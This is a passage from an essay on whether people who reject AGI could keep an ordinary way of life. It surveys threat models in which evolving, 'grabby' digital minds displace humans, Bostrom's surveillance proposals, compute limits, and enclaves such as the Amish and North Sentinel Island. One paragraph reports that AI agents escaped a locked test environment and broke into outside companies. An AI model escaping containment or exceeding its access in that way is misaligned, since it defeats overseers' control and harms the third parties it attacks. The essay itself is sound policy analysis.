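He also supposes that the AI economy begins by reserving Earth as a protected zone and respecting something like property rights. Even then, he guesses that most biological humans would be dead within 10 to 80 years. He thinks both the 80-year figure and the starting assumptions are very unrealistic. The range comes from his attempt to imagine the most optimistic version that seemed coherent to him, rather than from data.

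He argues, largely following the economist Robin Hanson, that because digital minds are easy to copy and modify, at least one lineage of them will probably be "grabby", meaning that it spreads and takes resources as fast as it can. For a while everyone can expand into unused parts of the solar system, but eventually these run out. With no single authority in charge, evolution then favours the minds that devote the largest share of their resources to growth. Minds that leave Earth's matter and sunlight to slow, weak beings give up resources they could use to grow, so they lose ground to minds that don't.

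This could happen quickly because digital minds might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, AIs would experience 1,000 years in a single year, enough time for many generations to replace one another. Arnold worries that even if the first generation were kind, and even if it altered itself so that it never felt tempted to take from people, its descendants would not stay that way.

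Arnold illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded player builds factories to make a rocket and get home. He tried not to harm the planet's native creatures, and when he found oil in the middle of one of their colonies, he spent a long time looking for another field. Then the creatures began attacking one of his iron mines, and he noticed how easily he could destroy their small camp and justify doing so. He recognises that a game is weak evidence about AI, so he adds real cases. The United States repeatedly pushed Native Americans onto worse land, and European states divided up Africa with little regard for what Africans wanted.

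Those cases show that ordinary human values don't reliably protect weaker people from stronger ones. European empires later gave up most of their colonies, and one commenter on the essay took this as a sign that moral reflection can change what powerful societies do. Another commenter argued that people carried out colonialism without evolving machines, so a few humans in control of AGI might treat everyone else just as badly.

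Arnold also borrows Hanson's idea that the present is a "Dream Time". For most of history, any surplus food led to a larger population, and most people lived near subsistence. In the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, which has let people spend on beautiful buildings and on helping strangers. If minds can copy themselves in seconds, population could catch up with wealth again, and people would no longer have spare resources to help strangers.

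The outcomes Arnold groups together differ greatly in how much compulsion they involve. People might die violently, or have too few children to replace themselves. They might have to abandon their humanity much faster than they would like. Or they might be "ambiguously-consensually-uploaded", where uploading means running a copy of someone's mind on a computer. Suppose an old man's pension buys less food and housing each year, and a company offers him a comfortable life as an upload. If he accepts because he would otherwise go hungry, his choice is non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition, though nobody has threatened him. He may also doubt whether the upload would be him, and if it would not, he would be agreeing to his own death.

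Arnold's argument depends most on there being no authority able to stop the grabby minds. He accepts that superintelligent AIs would probably see the danger and might agree to prevent it. But they would have to agree while the AIs that still cared about anything besides growth were strong enough to impose the agreement. He thinks those AIs might no longer be strong enough after even a year of rapid evolution.

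### Whether good values can keep up

Caring about people might not put anyone at a competitive disadvantage. Joe Carlsmith considered this in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He thinks biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all forms of labour, but he distinguishes the people or machines doing the work from the values directing it. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't have to be good at fighting. Human values could likewise stay influential if highly competitive AIs worked on behalf of people.

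Carlsmith then distinguishes two ways in which competition could still be harmful. In an arms race, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, so both could gain from an agreement. Such agreements are hard to make and enforce, but nobody wants the race for its own sake, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people reach them.

The other possibility is that some bad values have an advantage over good ones. Some writers counter this with the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can keep up with an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips by gathering resources just as ruthlessly, then use them differently at the end.

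Carlsmith's counterexample is a civilisation with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker wouldn't do it, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but the locusts would. They would gain nothing from an agreement to stop the waste, because they want to burn through resources. People with good values might also refuse to lie or exploit others, and they would have fragile human bodies to protect.

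The usual remedy is to stop such competitors from arising or growing too strong. That could mean banning the creation of AIs with locust-like values, or limiting reproduction, the settlement of space or military technology. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. He also suggests that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit one another, and consciousness might come with that, though he stresses that nobody knows. He tentatively concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least against locust-like values, despite the risks.

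### How much a strong defence would help

If people needed few resources to defend what they had, most of that control might be unnecessary. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at perhaps 80%. An attacker must send a great deal across the enormous distances between stars, while whoever arrived first can protect the place with a small fraction of its resources. If the locusts destroyed everything in the other 20% of cases, letting them compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

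The same commenter acknowledged that vacuum decay might be an exception. In this hypothetical process, empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys whatever it reaches. He thought there was around a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it, and walls and weapons would not protect against it. Both percentages are untested guesses about physics and engineering.

A commenter on Arnold's essay also pointed out that if a region of space has an unbeatable defence, people who fall behind would lose the chance to settle the rest of the universe but wouldn't go extinct. A strong but beatable defence would give less security. If an attacker must spend 1,000 times as much as the defender to win, and both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on weapons, the slow growers in the growth example would be safe for about 144 years. After that, the fast growers would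 have more than 1,000 times their resources.

Defence on Earth is also harder because people share the same air and live close together. A strong defence can make some things worse. If a dictator settled a distant star system and tortured people there, the defence would stop anyone outside from rescuing them.

### A guard strong enough to stop everyone

Arnold concludes that preventing a bad future requires a "pretty godlike" process. It would have to stay stronger than any grabby rival for as long as rivals could arise. It would also need the judgement to leave alone the many strange and valuable things that people and AIs might invent, including some that are rather grabby or inhuman.

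As Arnold recalls, Hanson replies to arguments like this by asking whether his opponents are against anything ever changing. Policing every possible replicator in the universe would take an almost absurd amount of power, and many attempts to do it would bring stagnation instead of safety. Arnold agrees and says this is why the problem is hard, but he doesn't see why it should make the alternative acceptable.

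However, stopping dangerous change need not mean stopping all change. One commenter observed that change might only have to slow greatly, and that people could keep experimenting in digital worlds while the physical world changed slowly. This would suit someone who cares mostly about art or friendship better than someone who wants to settle another star system.

Another commenter defended muddling through. He imagined a person in 1712 who saw the first industrial steam engines and wanted to make sure things went well. She might have foreseen steam-powered mills and ships but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and a detailed plan for a permanently good future would certainly have failed. Anything drastic she managed to do would probably have made things worse. He also doubted that the people who would get such power today could be trusted with it, and feared an authoritarian future that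 nobody could escape.

Arnold replied that one can still reason ahead a little, and that anyone who saw an early steam train and didn't expect enormous changes would have been badly wrong. But he conceded that he has no plan for reaching lasting safeguards that doesn't involve some muddling through. Both expect people to improvise, but Arnold thinks they should work towards a permanent safeguard, while the commenter thinks trying to create one is more dangerous than not trying.

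A less ambitious government might manage with taxes and antitrust laws, revised every few years as new problems appeared. That would work only while the government remained stronger than those it regulated. A government that grew at 2% a year would need to hold the companies it supervised to about the same rate, or find a way to grow as fast as they did.

### Bostrom's urn

Even if nobody tried to grow at others' expense, a few people might use new technology to destroy what everyone else had. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

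He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one used here for catastrophe, because humanity could recover from such an event.

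| Type | What makes the technology dangerous | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction easily | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using it destructively | Whichever side launches its nuclear weapons first can escape retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing a little damage | Carbon dioxide warms the planet several times as much as it really does |
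| 0 | It carries a hidden risk, and nobody intends any harm | A physics experiment converts the Earth into a strange form of matter |

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks halting all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he thinks it may be wise to avoid particular dangerous research. Changing motives would do little against a technology that lets individuals cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

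That effect is small because so little is known about future weapons. A disaster might need thousands of willing attackers or only one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, halving the supply of attackers makes a difference in about 10% of cases, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude and the range covers three. If the range covers six orders of magnitude, halving the supply makes a difference in about 5% of cases.

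### A camera round every neck

To stop individuals whom no punishment would deter, a state would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom describes how this could work in a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, including most buildings. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

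Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output. For today's population, that would be a little over $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. But he uses $140 to illustrate what would be affordable and doesn't derive it from the prices of cameras, computing and staff.

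The system would also have to be extremely reliable. If one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Suppose each tries once, and a single success could kill billions. To keep the expected number of successes at or below 0.1, the police could miss no more than one attempt in 80,000. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

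One unmonitored country could be enough for an attacker, so Bostrom also sees a need for global governance. He writes that a state that refused the necessary surveillance because it valued privacy would be a delinquent member of the international community, much like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries would have grounds to make its citizens wear the tags even if those citizens had voted freely and overwhelmingly against doing so.

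Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He also reaches no overall judgement about surveillance or world government. He accepts that they could help despots prevent rebellion, make people afraid to be unusual, and leave humanity stuck with a bad regime and no chance to try an alternative. Since an emergency could give governments only days or hours to respond, he suggests that they might build a surveillance system in advance but mostly leave it switched off. A later government could still turn it on and use it for repression. He hopes that cryptography could reduce this danger by requiring several independent groups to approve any use of the system.

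In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new harms. Hanson also says that nobody has shown him data in which small groups become deadlier over time. He quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. The heaviest weapons have so far needed large teams to support them.

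This evidence counts against the common claim that the danger is already rising. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns technologies that don't exist yet, and one dangerous discovery could follow a long run of safe ones. But a hypothesis that no past record can count against is a poor basis for putting cameras on 8 billion people. Hanson makes a related point with the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. An unlikely disaster that calls for more government may be very hard to weigh against an equally unlikely one that calls for less, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

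Surveillance might also turn some people into attackers. A man who would never have hurt anyone might come to hate a state that watched him in his kitchen. If the tags doubled the number of would-be attackers, the police would have to halve the share of attempts they miss to keep the risk the same.

### Limiting a few companies

Controlling the rare things that a dangerous technology needs would be far less intrusive. In biology, Bostrom suggests that governments could allow only a few closely monitored firms to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it.

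Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes something similar for AI. He would bar systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, because he thinks that combination would let AI replace people altogether. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which might be brilliant at designing drugs but couldn't also run a business by itself. He wants four measures:

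- Companies would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- Laws, and security features built into the chips, would set hard limits on that computation.
- Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.
- Regulators would demand stronger evidence of safety for more capable systems.

Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits through them. Governments would need to monitor chip factories and data centres, but not private homes. Unlike Arnold and Carlsmith, who ask how to live with very powerful AI, Aguirre wants to keep AGI from being built until people know how to govern it. He leaves open the possibility of building it later if humanity as a whole decides to.

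Enforcement through chips might become harder over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years and one in about 17. An inspector can easily find a building with 100,000 chips, but finding a single chip might mean searching homes. Aguirre's limits could therefore begin as rules for a few companies but eventually require something closer to Bostrom's tags, unless the chips' security features kept working or people found other defences.

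### Asking for brakes

AI companies may want limits that none of them would adopt alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. In the statement, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warn that AI research done by AI could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work.

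The signatories want the ability to brake if necessary, though they disagree among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause. The Statement on Superintelligence went much further and demanded a prohibition. It had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it in 2025.

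Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. A company that races alone gets 4, and one that slows alone gets 1. Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. If a government imposes a fine worth 2 on any company that races, racing alone brings only 2, less than the 3 from slowing together, and racing together brings 0, less than the 1 from slowing alone. Both companies then slow down and get 3 instead of 2.

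Each company would therefore have reason to agree to a rule that compelled it, like Pettit's drinker who asks a friend to keep the key to his cupboard. But this depends on each company's payoffs. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer a race to a joint slowdown, and the fine would force it to slow down against its will. A slowdown would also harm patients waiting for a cure that faster AI progress might bring, and they are not players in the game.

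The request came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios quotes Sam Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepares for new capabilities. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to coordinate. They wrote that joint efforts to slow development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). A voluntary agreement would be quicker than a treaty, but without a penalty such as a fine, every company would still gain by breaking it.

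### Who would have to change

These limits would affect very different numbers of people. The table lists each rule's likely effects on the companies and individuals it covers, and on the dairy farmer who wants her life to stay the same.

| Limit | Who has to stop doing something | Who has to accept monitoring | Effect on the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's ban on AGI | Companies that would build it | Chip makers and data centres | She goes without whatever AGI would have given her |
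| A ban on locust-like AIs | Anyone who could create one | AI developers, and later perhaps many computer owners | Little at first |
| A cap on how fast anyone's holdings may grow | The fastest-growing owners | Large companies and investors | Her land is safer |
| DNA made only by licensed firms | People who want their own machine | The firms and their customers | She orders her herd's vaccines from a firm |
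| Bostrom's freedom tags | Mainly people preparing an attack | Everyone | She wears cameras while she milks the cows |

Most of these rules would change ordinary life little, because few people want to build an AGI or settle another galaxy. The cap on growth would even protect the farmer from being priced out. It would mostly restrict wealthy owners, who would keep what they had but give up some possible gains. This would reduce their freedom, but less severely than losing a home or an occupation would.

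The tags are different because they would change the life of someone who had no dangerous technology and didn't want any. She would know that software was analysing her prayers and her quarrels with her husband. A community whose religion forbade cameras would have to break its rules or face punishment, however little danger it posed. By the five questions used earlier to judge compulsion, the tags score badly on the number of people affected and on exit, and their score on accountability would depend on who controlled the system.

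The kind of limit a society needs depends largely on what it takes to make a weapon. The state can watch rare machines or very large data centres, but if anyone can make the weapon from things found in a kitchen, it has to watch people or find a way to make the weapon less harmful. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and mentions better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks. These could greatly reduce how closely people had to be watched. In the earlier example, the police could miss only one attempt in 80,000. If filters and vaccines stopped nine plagues out of ten, the police could miss one in 8,000 for the same level of risk.

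## Letting people keep their old way of life

Even if the police have to search for plague weapons, a rich society could leave most other choices to individuals. It could let people who dislike the new world keep living as they did before, and pay whatever that costs.

### What it would cost

Suppose one person in a hundred, or 80 million people today, wants nothing to do with AGI. Giving each of them $20,000 worth of goods a year would cost $1.6 trillion, about 1.4% of what the world now produces. If AGI made the economy 50 times larger, the same goods would cost about 0.03% of output. Everyone else would have to give up about $200 a year from an average income of roughly $700,000.

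The strongest argument that compulsion is avoidable is that a society with AGI would have less reason to use it. Rulers have often forced people to change in order to get crops, taxes or soldiers from them. A society with AGI could get its crops and soldiers from machines, so it would gain little by making the last dairy farmers modernise, and letting them carry on would cost almost nothing.

The argument works less well for land. If each of the 80 million needs two hectares, together they need about 3% of the world's farmland, and economic growth doesn't reduce that share. Factories that made food could free a lot of farmland. But if the dissenters' numbers doubled every 20 years, as the Amish population in North America roughly has, they would need all the world's farmland within about a century. Somebody would then have to limit their farms, families or territory, so even a rich society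 can promise to leave only a fixed number of people alone on a fixed amount of land, not all their descendants.

### A right to normalcy

A writer on LessWrong wants to keep living an ordinary life, in a biological body on Earth, whatever AGI makes possible. The writer would object to being killed even if a happy simulation of the same brain were running near a distant black hole. The post suggests that people may have a moral, rather than legal, "right to normalcy". On this view, the same kind of right makes it wrong to drop iPhones on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants drive away almost everyone who lands.

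The writer has doubts about the idea. Economic growth of 2% a year is normal, but 300 years of it would make the economy about 380 times larger, and the world would no longer be normal. It is also unclear how long protection should last. It could last for as long as the islanders would have survived without help, or until the last stars burn out. The writer also finds it somewhat undignified to be "sentinelized", or preserved as the islanders are, though this may be the best compromise available. One reason for unease is that the islanders' safety depends on a government they have never heard of, which could change its mind at any time.

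One commenter proposed that a just utopia should have an "opt-out button" that lets anyone return to their old life, so that nobody ends up worse off. Pressing the button could bring back the dairy farmer's house and herd, but not the neighbours who had moved away, unless they pressed it too.

Another commenter suggested that people who want a mundane life could live in a simulation and block their memory of having entered it. The simulation could include neighbours who never moved away, but if they were conscious, they would be trapped there, and if they weren't, the farmer would be spending her life with things that only acted like people. The post's writer replied more simply that ordinary values concern real, physical things.

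Other commenters worried about people who opt out without knowing what they are giving up. One commenter wanted people to be educated before they choose, because someone who chooses to die at 80 might choose differently if she understood what another 500 years could be like. This would be easy to arrange for the farmer, but educating the islanders would end the way of life they were deciding whether to keep.

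### Dividing the universe

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on LessWrong in October 2025, extends the abundance argument to the whole universe. It distinguishes two kinds of values, which one person can hold at the same time. Mundane values, such as raising children or going to parties, can be satisfied with limited resources, but those resources must be nearby and available soon. Exotic values, such as creating as much well-being as possible, can always use more resources, and it doesn't matter where or when they are used. The essay proposes giving Earth and the near future to mundane values, and distant galaxies and the far future to exotic ones.

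The innermost of its ten levels is the present world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries. Beyond that they have mechanical bodies, and further still they live in virtual worlds. The outermost level may contain no conscious beings, only matter arranged however people's idealised values favour.

To show why both sides would accept this, the essay supposes that mundane values count nearby resources 100 times as heavily as distant ones, and exotic values do the reverse.

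| Division | Score for mundane values | Score for exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane values get everything nearby, exotic values everything distant | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |
| Exotic values get everything | 0 | 101 |

Under the second arrangement, each side scores 100 out of a possible 101, or about 99% of what it could get. The essay describes this as a 99/1 split, in which exotic values get 99% of the cosmos and mundane values get the remaining 1%, which leaves both 99% satisfied.

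Even 1% is far more than people need to live ordinary lives. The essay quotes an example from MacAskill's *Better Futures* in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. It also cites an estimate that humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting aliens. At the low end of that range, the utilitarians would give up 0.001% of the galaxies.

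The author nevertheless thinks this outcome is only about 5% likely, because it depends on four premises.

| Premise | Author's odds | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% | Humanity dies out before dividing anything |
| Both kinds of values have comparable influence at the time | 50% | One group, or an AI with alien goals, dominates |
| They still want different resources | 45% | People tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, and the AIs go after the stars |
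| The division lasts | 30% | Nobody enforces the agreement, or attack becomes easier than defence |

Multiplying the odds gives 5%, though the author calls this calculation naive and says further thought could easily change the estimate. The estimate includes the risk of extinction, so it should be somewhat higher if we assume no catastrophe. It also differs from the probability that ordinary people will be left in peace, which could happen even if one of the premises failed. If hardly anyone held exotic values, for example, the second premise would fail, but people on Earth could carry on as before. The 30% for persistence is more worrying, because a protected way of life is worth much less if the protection may lapse. For the same reason, the author prefers dividing space to dividing time. If ordinary people had Earth for only a million years, somebody would eventually come to convert their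 descendants into something else.

The author expects a similar division whether people trade, bargain or fight, since each side would fight hardest for what it valued most. The argument is least convincing for war. One commenter expected the winner of any real war to take everything, and said the essay seemed to start from an attractive future and work backwards to arguments for it. The author accepted the second criticism.

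Some people's ideal futures are also incompatible. The same commenter imagined one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who would find a fully AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The author replied that people who care that much about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount of it, so they would prefer the distant galaxies. But the author also raised a harder case that spare galaxies would not settle, the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple there, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

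### Nozick's framework and Kukathas's islands

Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas worked out how different ways of life could coexist on one planet. The last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* starts from a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world you like, including the people in it, but they can then stay or imagine worlds of their own. You can't specify that everyone in your world likes it best. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick calls a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live.

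The dairy farmer might imagine a village with 40 farms, a priest and a vet. But if the vet would rather work with AI-designed medicines, he leaves for a world that has them, so she can keep only the neighbours who want the same village she does.

Nozick's "framework for utopia" lets people form any community they like and protects their freedom to enter and leave. A community can have much stricter rules than the framework itself. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) gives the Amish as an example and says there is no basis for forbidding such communities as long as they don't hold anyone captive.

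According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick divided utopians by how they treat people who disagree. Existential utopians are content to live in their own community, missionary utopians try to persuade everyone else to join, and imperialistic utopians are willing to use force. Nozick's framework allows all but the imperialistic kind. In 1978 he noted that about 6% of adult Israelis had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a socialist commune, though others could have joined. He suspected that socialists were tempted to impose their system because they sensed how few people would volunteer. People who want the whole world to stay as it was before AGI could face the same temptation.

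Bader points out that communities, unlike imagined worlds, affect one another, and that moving between them can be very hard. People may therefore stay in a community they don't like. Suppose 40 of a community's 100 adults would prefer to live elsewhere, but 30 of them can't bear to lose their families. Only ten leave, and a visitor might conclude that the 90 who stayed were content. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) adds that a community might lie to its members and withhold information from them. The post calls for making it easier to leave and for some way to settle disputes between communities.

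*The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society, which it compares to a sea with many islands. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that each group in such a society makes its own rules and can enforce them on its members, and anyone who won't comply leaves or is excluded. The society is liberal because people can move between the islands, though many of the islands may not be liberal themselves. Most liberals think a free society needs freedom of association and exit, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking these are enough.

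Liberals who put toleration first tend to agree with him that the state has no wrong to correct if members can leave the group. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* explains that those who put autonomy first also want the state to protect people inside the group, such as women whose community limits their education and careers. William Galston takes a position between the two. He would let groups break many liberal rules internally, but Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Pluralism* reports that he requires the right of exit to be "effective, and not merely formal".

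Private groups can also make exit impossible without holding anyone captive. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical case in which white residents refuse to be in the same room as one family and ostracise any white person who won't join them. Each resident is only exercising freedom of association, but together they create something like apartheid, which the family has no practical way to escape. Something similar could happen to people who avoid AI. If every bank and hospital refused to deal with them, they would be free to leave their own community but would face the same refusals wherever they went.

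### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel is an Indian island about the size of Manhattan. Outsiders have counted its people only from a distance, and most estimates range from about 50 to 200. A 1956 regulation protects the tribes of the Andaman Islands. Indian authorities forbid anyone to come within five nautical miles of North Sentinel, and the coastguard and navy patrol the area.

The islanders have good reason to distrust visitors. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children to the colonial capital. They fell ill and both adults died, so he sent the children home with presents. Elsewhere in the Andamans, disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people in 1858 to 19 in 1961.

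From 1967 the Indian government sent parties to leave coconuts and other gifts on the beach. The islanders sometimes took the gifts and sometimes shot arrows, one of which hit a film director in 1974. In January 1991 they took coconuts from the visitors' hands for the first time. The government ended the visits a few years later, partly because visitors could bring diseases to which the islanders had no immunity.

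After the 2004 tsunami, a man on the beach of North Sentinel Island aimed an arrow at a helicopter looking for survivors. The islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore in 2006, and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. India did not prosecute any islanders for the killings. In March 2025 another American landed, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, and got away safely, but Indian police arrested him.

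The islanders know that other people exist. They have seen ships and helicopters, and they have taken iron from a cargo ship that ran aground in 1981. But nobody outside the island is known to speak their language, so nobody can have told them about antibiotics or asked whether they want any. If a child there were dying of an infected wound, the mother wouldn't know that a cure was a short boat trip away. So although the islanders have clearly refused visitors, we can't conclude that they have refused medicine.

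At present, telling the islanders about the outside world could kill them, because visitors could bring diseases. AGI might make it possible to tell them safely, by working out their language from recordings and sending machines that carry no germs. India would then have to decide whether to offer information the islanders hadn't asked for, and it could no longer give disease as the main reason for keeping silent.

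### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group with more than 400,000 members in North America, know a great deal about the technology they avoid. Wetmore, a researcher who has studied how they choose, told Quartz that they watch what a new tool does to everyone else, and each community can then vote on it. They accept hospital treatment and rides in other people's trucks, but they refuse to own cars because they think cars weaken the community. The rules differ between parishes (Kelly, 2010, *Lessons of Amish Hackers*).

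Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes one result of this process in a settlement she studied, where about 100 construction crews went out to work every day and needed to make calls. The ministers feared that text messages would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring pornography. The settlement developed a "black-box phone", a landline phone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. It runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter, is awkward to carry and can't send texts. Crew members share it and can hear one another's calls.

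An Amish settlement might treat AI in the same way, keeping one machine in a shared workshop that answered questions aloud about crops or accounts but did not chat. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd recommends that other communities make similar choices together, since parents find it easier to refuse a child a phone when her friends don't have one either. He also suggests building AIs that each draw on one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism.

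The Amish way of judging new technologies takes time. Humanitas' *The Amish are pro-technology* reports that some communities had been deciding about mobile phones for more than ten years. If AGI brought a decade's worth of new products every year, a community that needed ten years to judge each one would always be judging products that outsiders had stopped using.

The Amish also rely on outsiders for customers. Ems met a furniture maker named Daniel, whose mostly non-Amish buyers had moved their orders online. He kept their business by using a service that turns emails into faxes. A service like that would not protect him if robots made equally good tables for a tenth of the price.

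The Amish won their exemptions from American law through decades of conflict. In 1961 federal agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who wouldn't pay social security tax because he objected to public insurance. In 1965 Congress let self-employed members of groups like his opt out if they gave up their benefits and their group looked after its own dependants. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that an Amish employer still had to pay the tax for his workers, but in 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers. American law also lets conscientious objectors do civilian service instead of fighting, and the Supreme Court has exempted the Amish from some schooling.

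A state can punish people for keeping their way of life. Kentucky jailed several Amish men in 2011 and 2012 for refusing to put orange safety triangles on their buggies, before it changed the law to allow reflective tape. In 1918 two members of a related pacifist group, the Hutterites, died after harsh treatment in military prisons for refusing to serve, and most Hutterite colonies moved to Canada. After a worldwide transition to AGI, a persecuted group might have no other country where it could live as it wants.

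### What an enclave needs

| Need | North Sentinel Island | The Amish |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Indian authorities reserve the whole island | Families buy farms at market prices |
| Defence | Bows and arrows, and Indian patrols | The police and army of a country they won't fight for |
| Supplies | Forest, sea and salvaged metal | Farming, and sales to outsiders |
| Control of what enters | The islanders and India both keep visitors away | Each church decides, though members bend the rules |
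| Exit | No known case of anyone leaving by choice | Members may leave, but may lose their family and friends |

A reserve gives people more secure land than a market does, because nobody can outbid them for it. But it also limits them to one place, and somebody has to decide where its borders are. Neither group could defeat a modern army, so both depend on outsiders who are willing to protect them and stay strong enough to do it.

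Money can't solve every problem with supplies. Byler didn't want the government's insurance, and a community like his might also refuse an income from AI companies. It could accept land and a promise to buy its furniture, but if outsiders bought the furniture only out of kindness, the craftsmen might reasonably feel like exhibits.

Whoever controls what enters an enclave also has power over the people inside. *Stratified Utopia* recommends "firewalls" that block information from the outer levels, because people might lose interest in ordinary life if they knew what was happening in distant galaxies. But those people wouldn't know that others were living far longer or better, so they couldn't choose to join them. The author admits that this seems unjust, and suggests moving people to a higher level when they die if they would approve on reflection. The Amish arrangement is better in this respect,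 because the Amish aren't cut off from the outside world and can see what they are giving up. Ems knew a minister who used a smartphone and had a Facebook account, and she met many people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it.

Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, notes that the right of exit depends partly on the society a person would enter and on her position in the group. For example, an American normally needs ten years of Social Security contributions to qualify for a pension, so someone who left the Amish at 60 after a lifetime of exemption would normally have to work until 70 to get one. Leaving could be much harder after AGI. A woman who left a village that had kept its 2020s way of life for 80 years might not know how to rent a room or recognise a fraud. By the earlier arithmetic, a rich society could easily afford to give every leaver a home, an income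 and a patient teacher, but this help wouldn't make the woman's family speak to her again.

Children can't use the right to leave their community unless somebody tells them about the alternatives. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that Nozick saw this problem but didn't solve it.

### What stays compulsory

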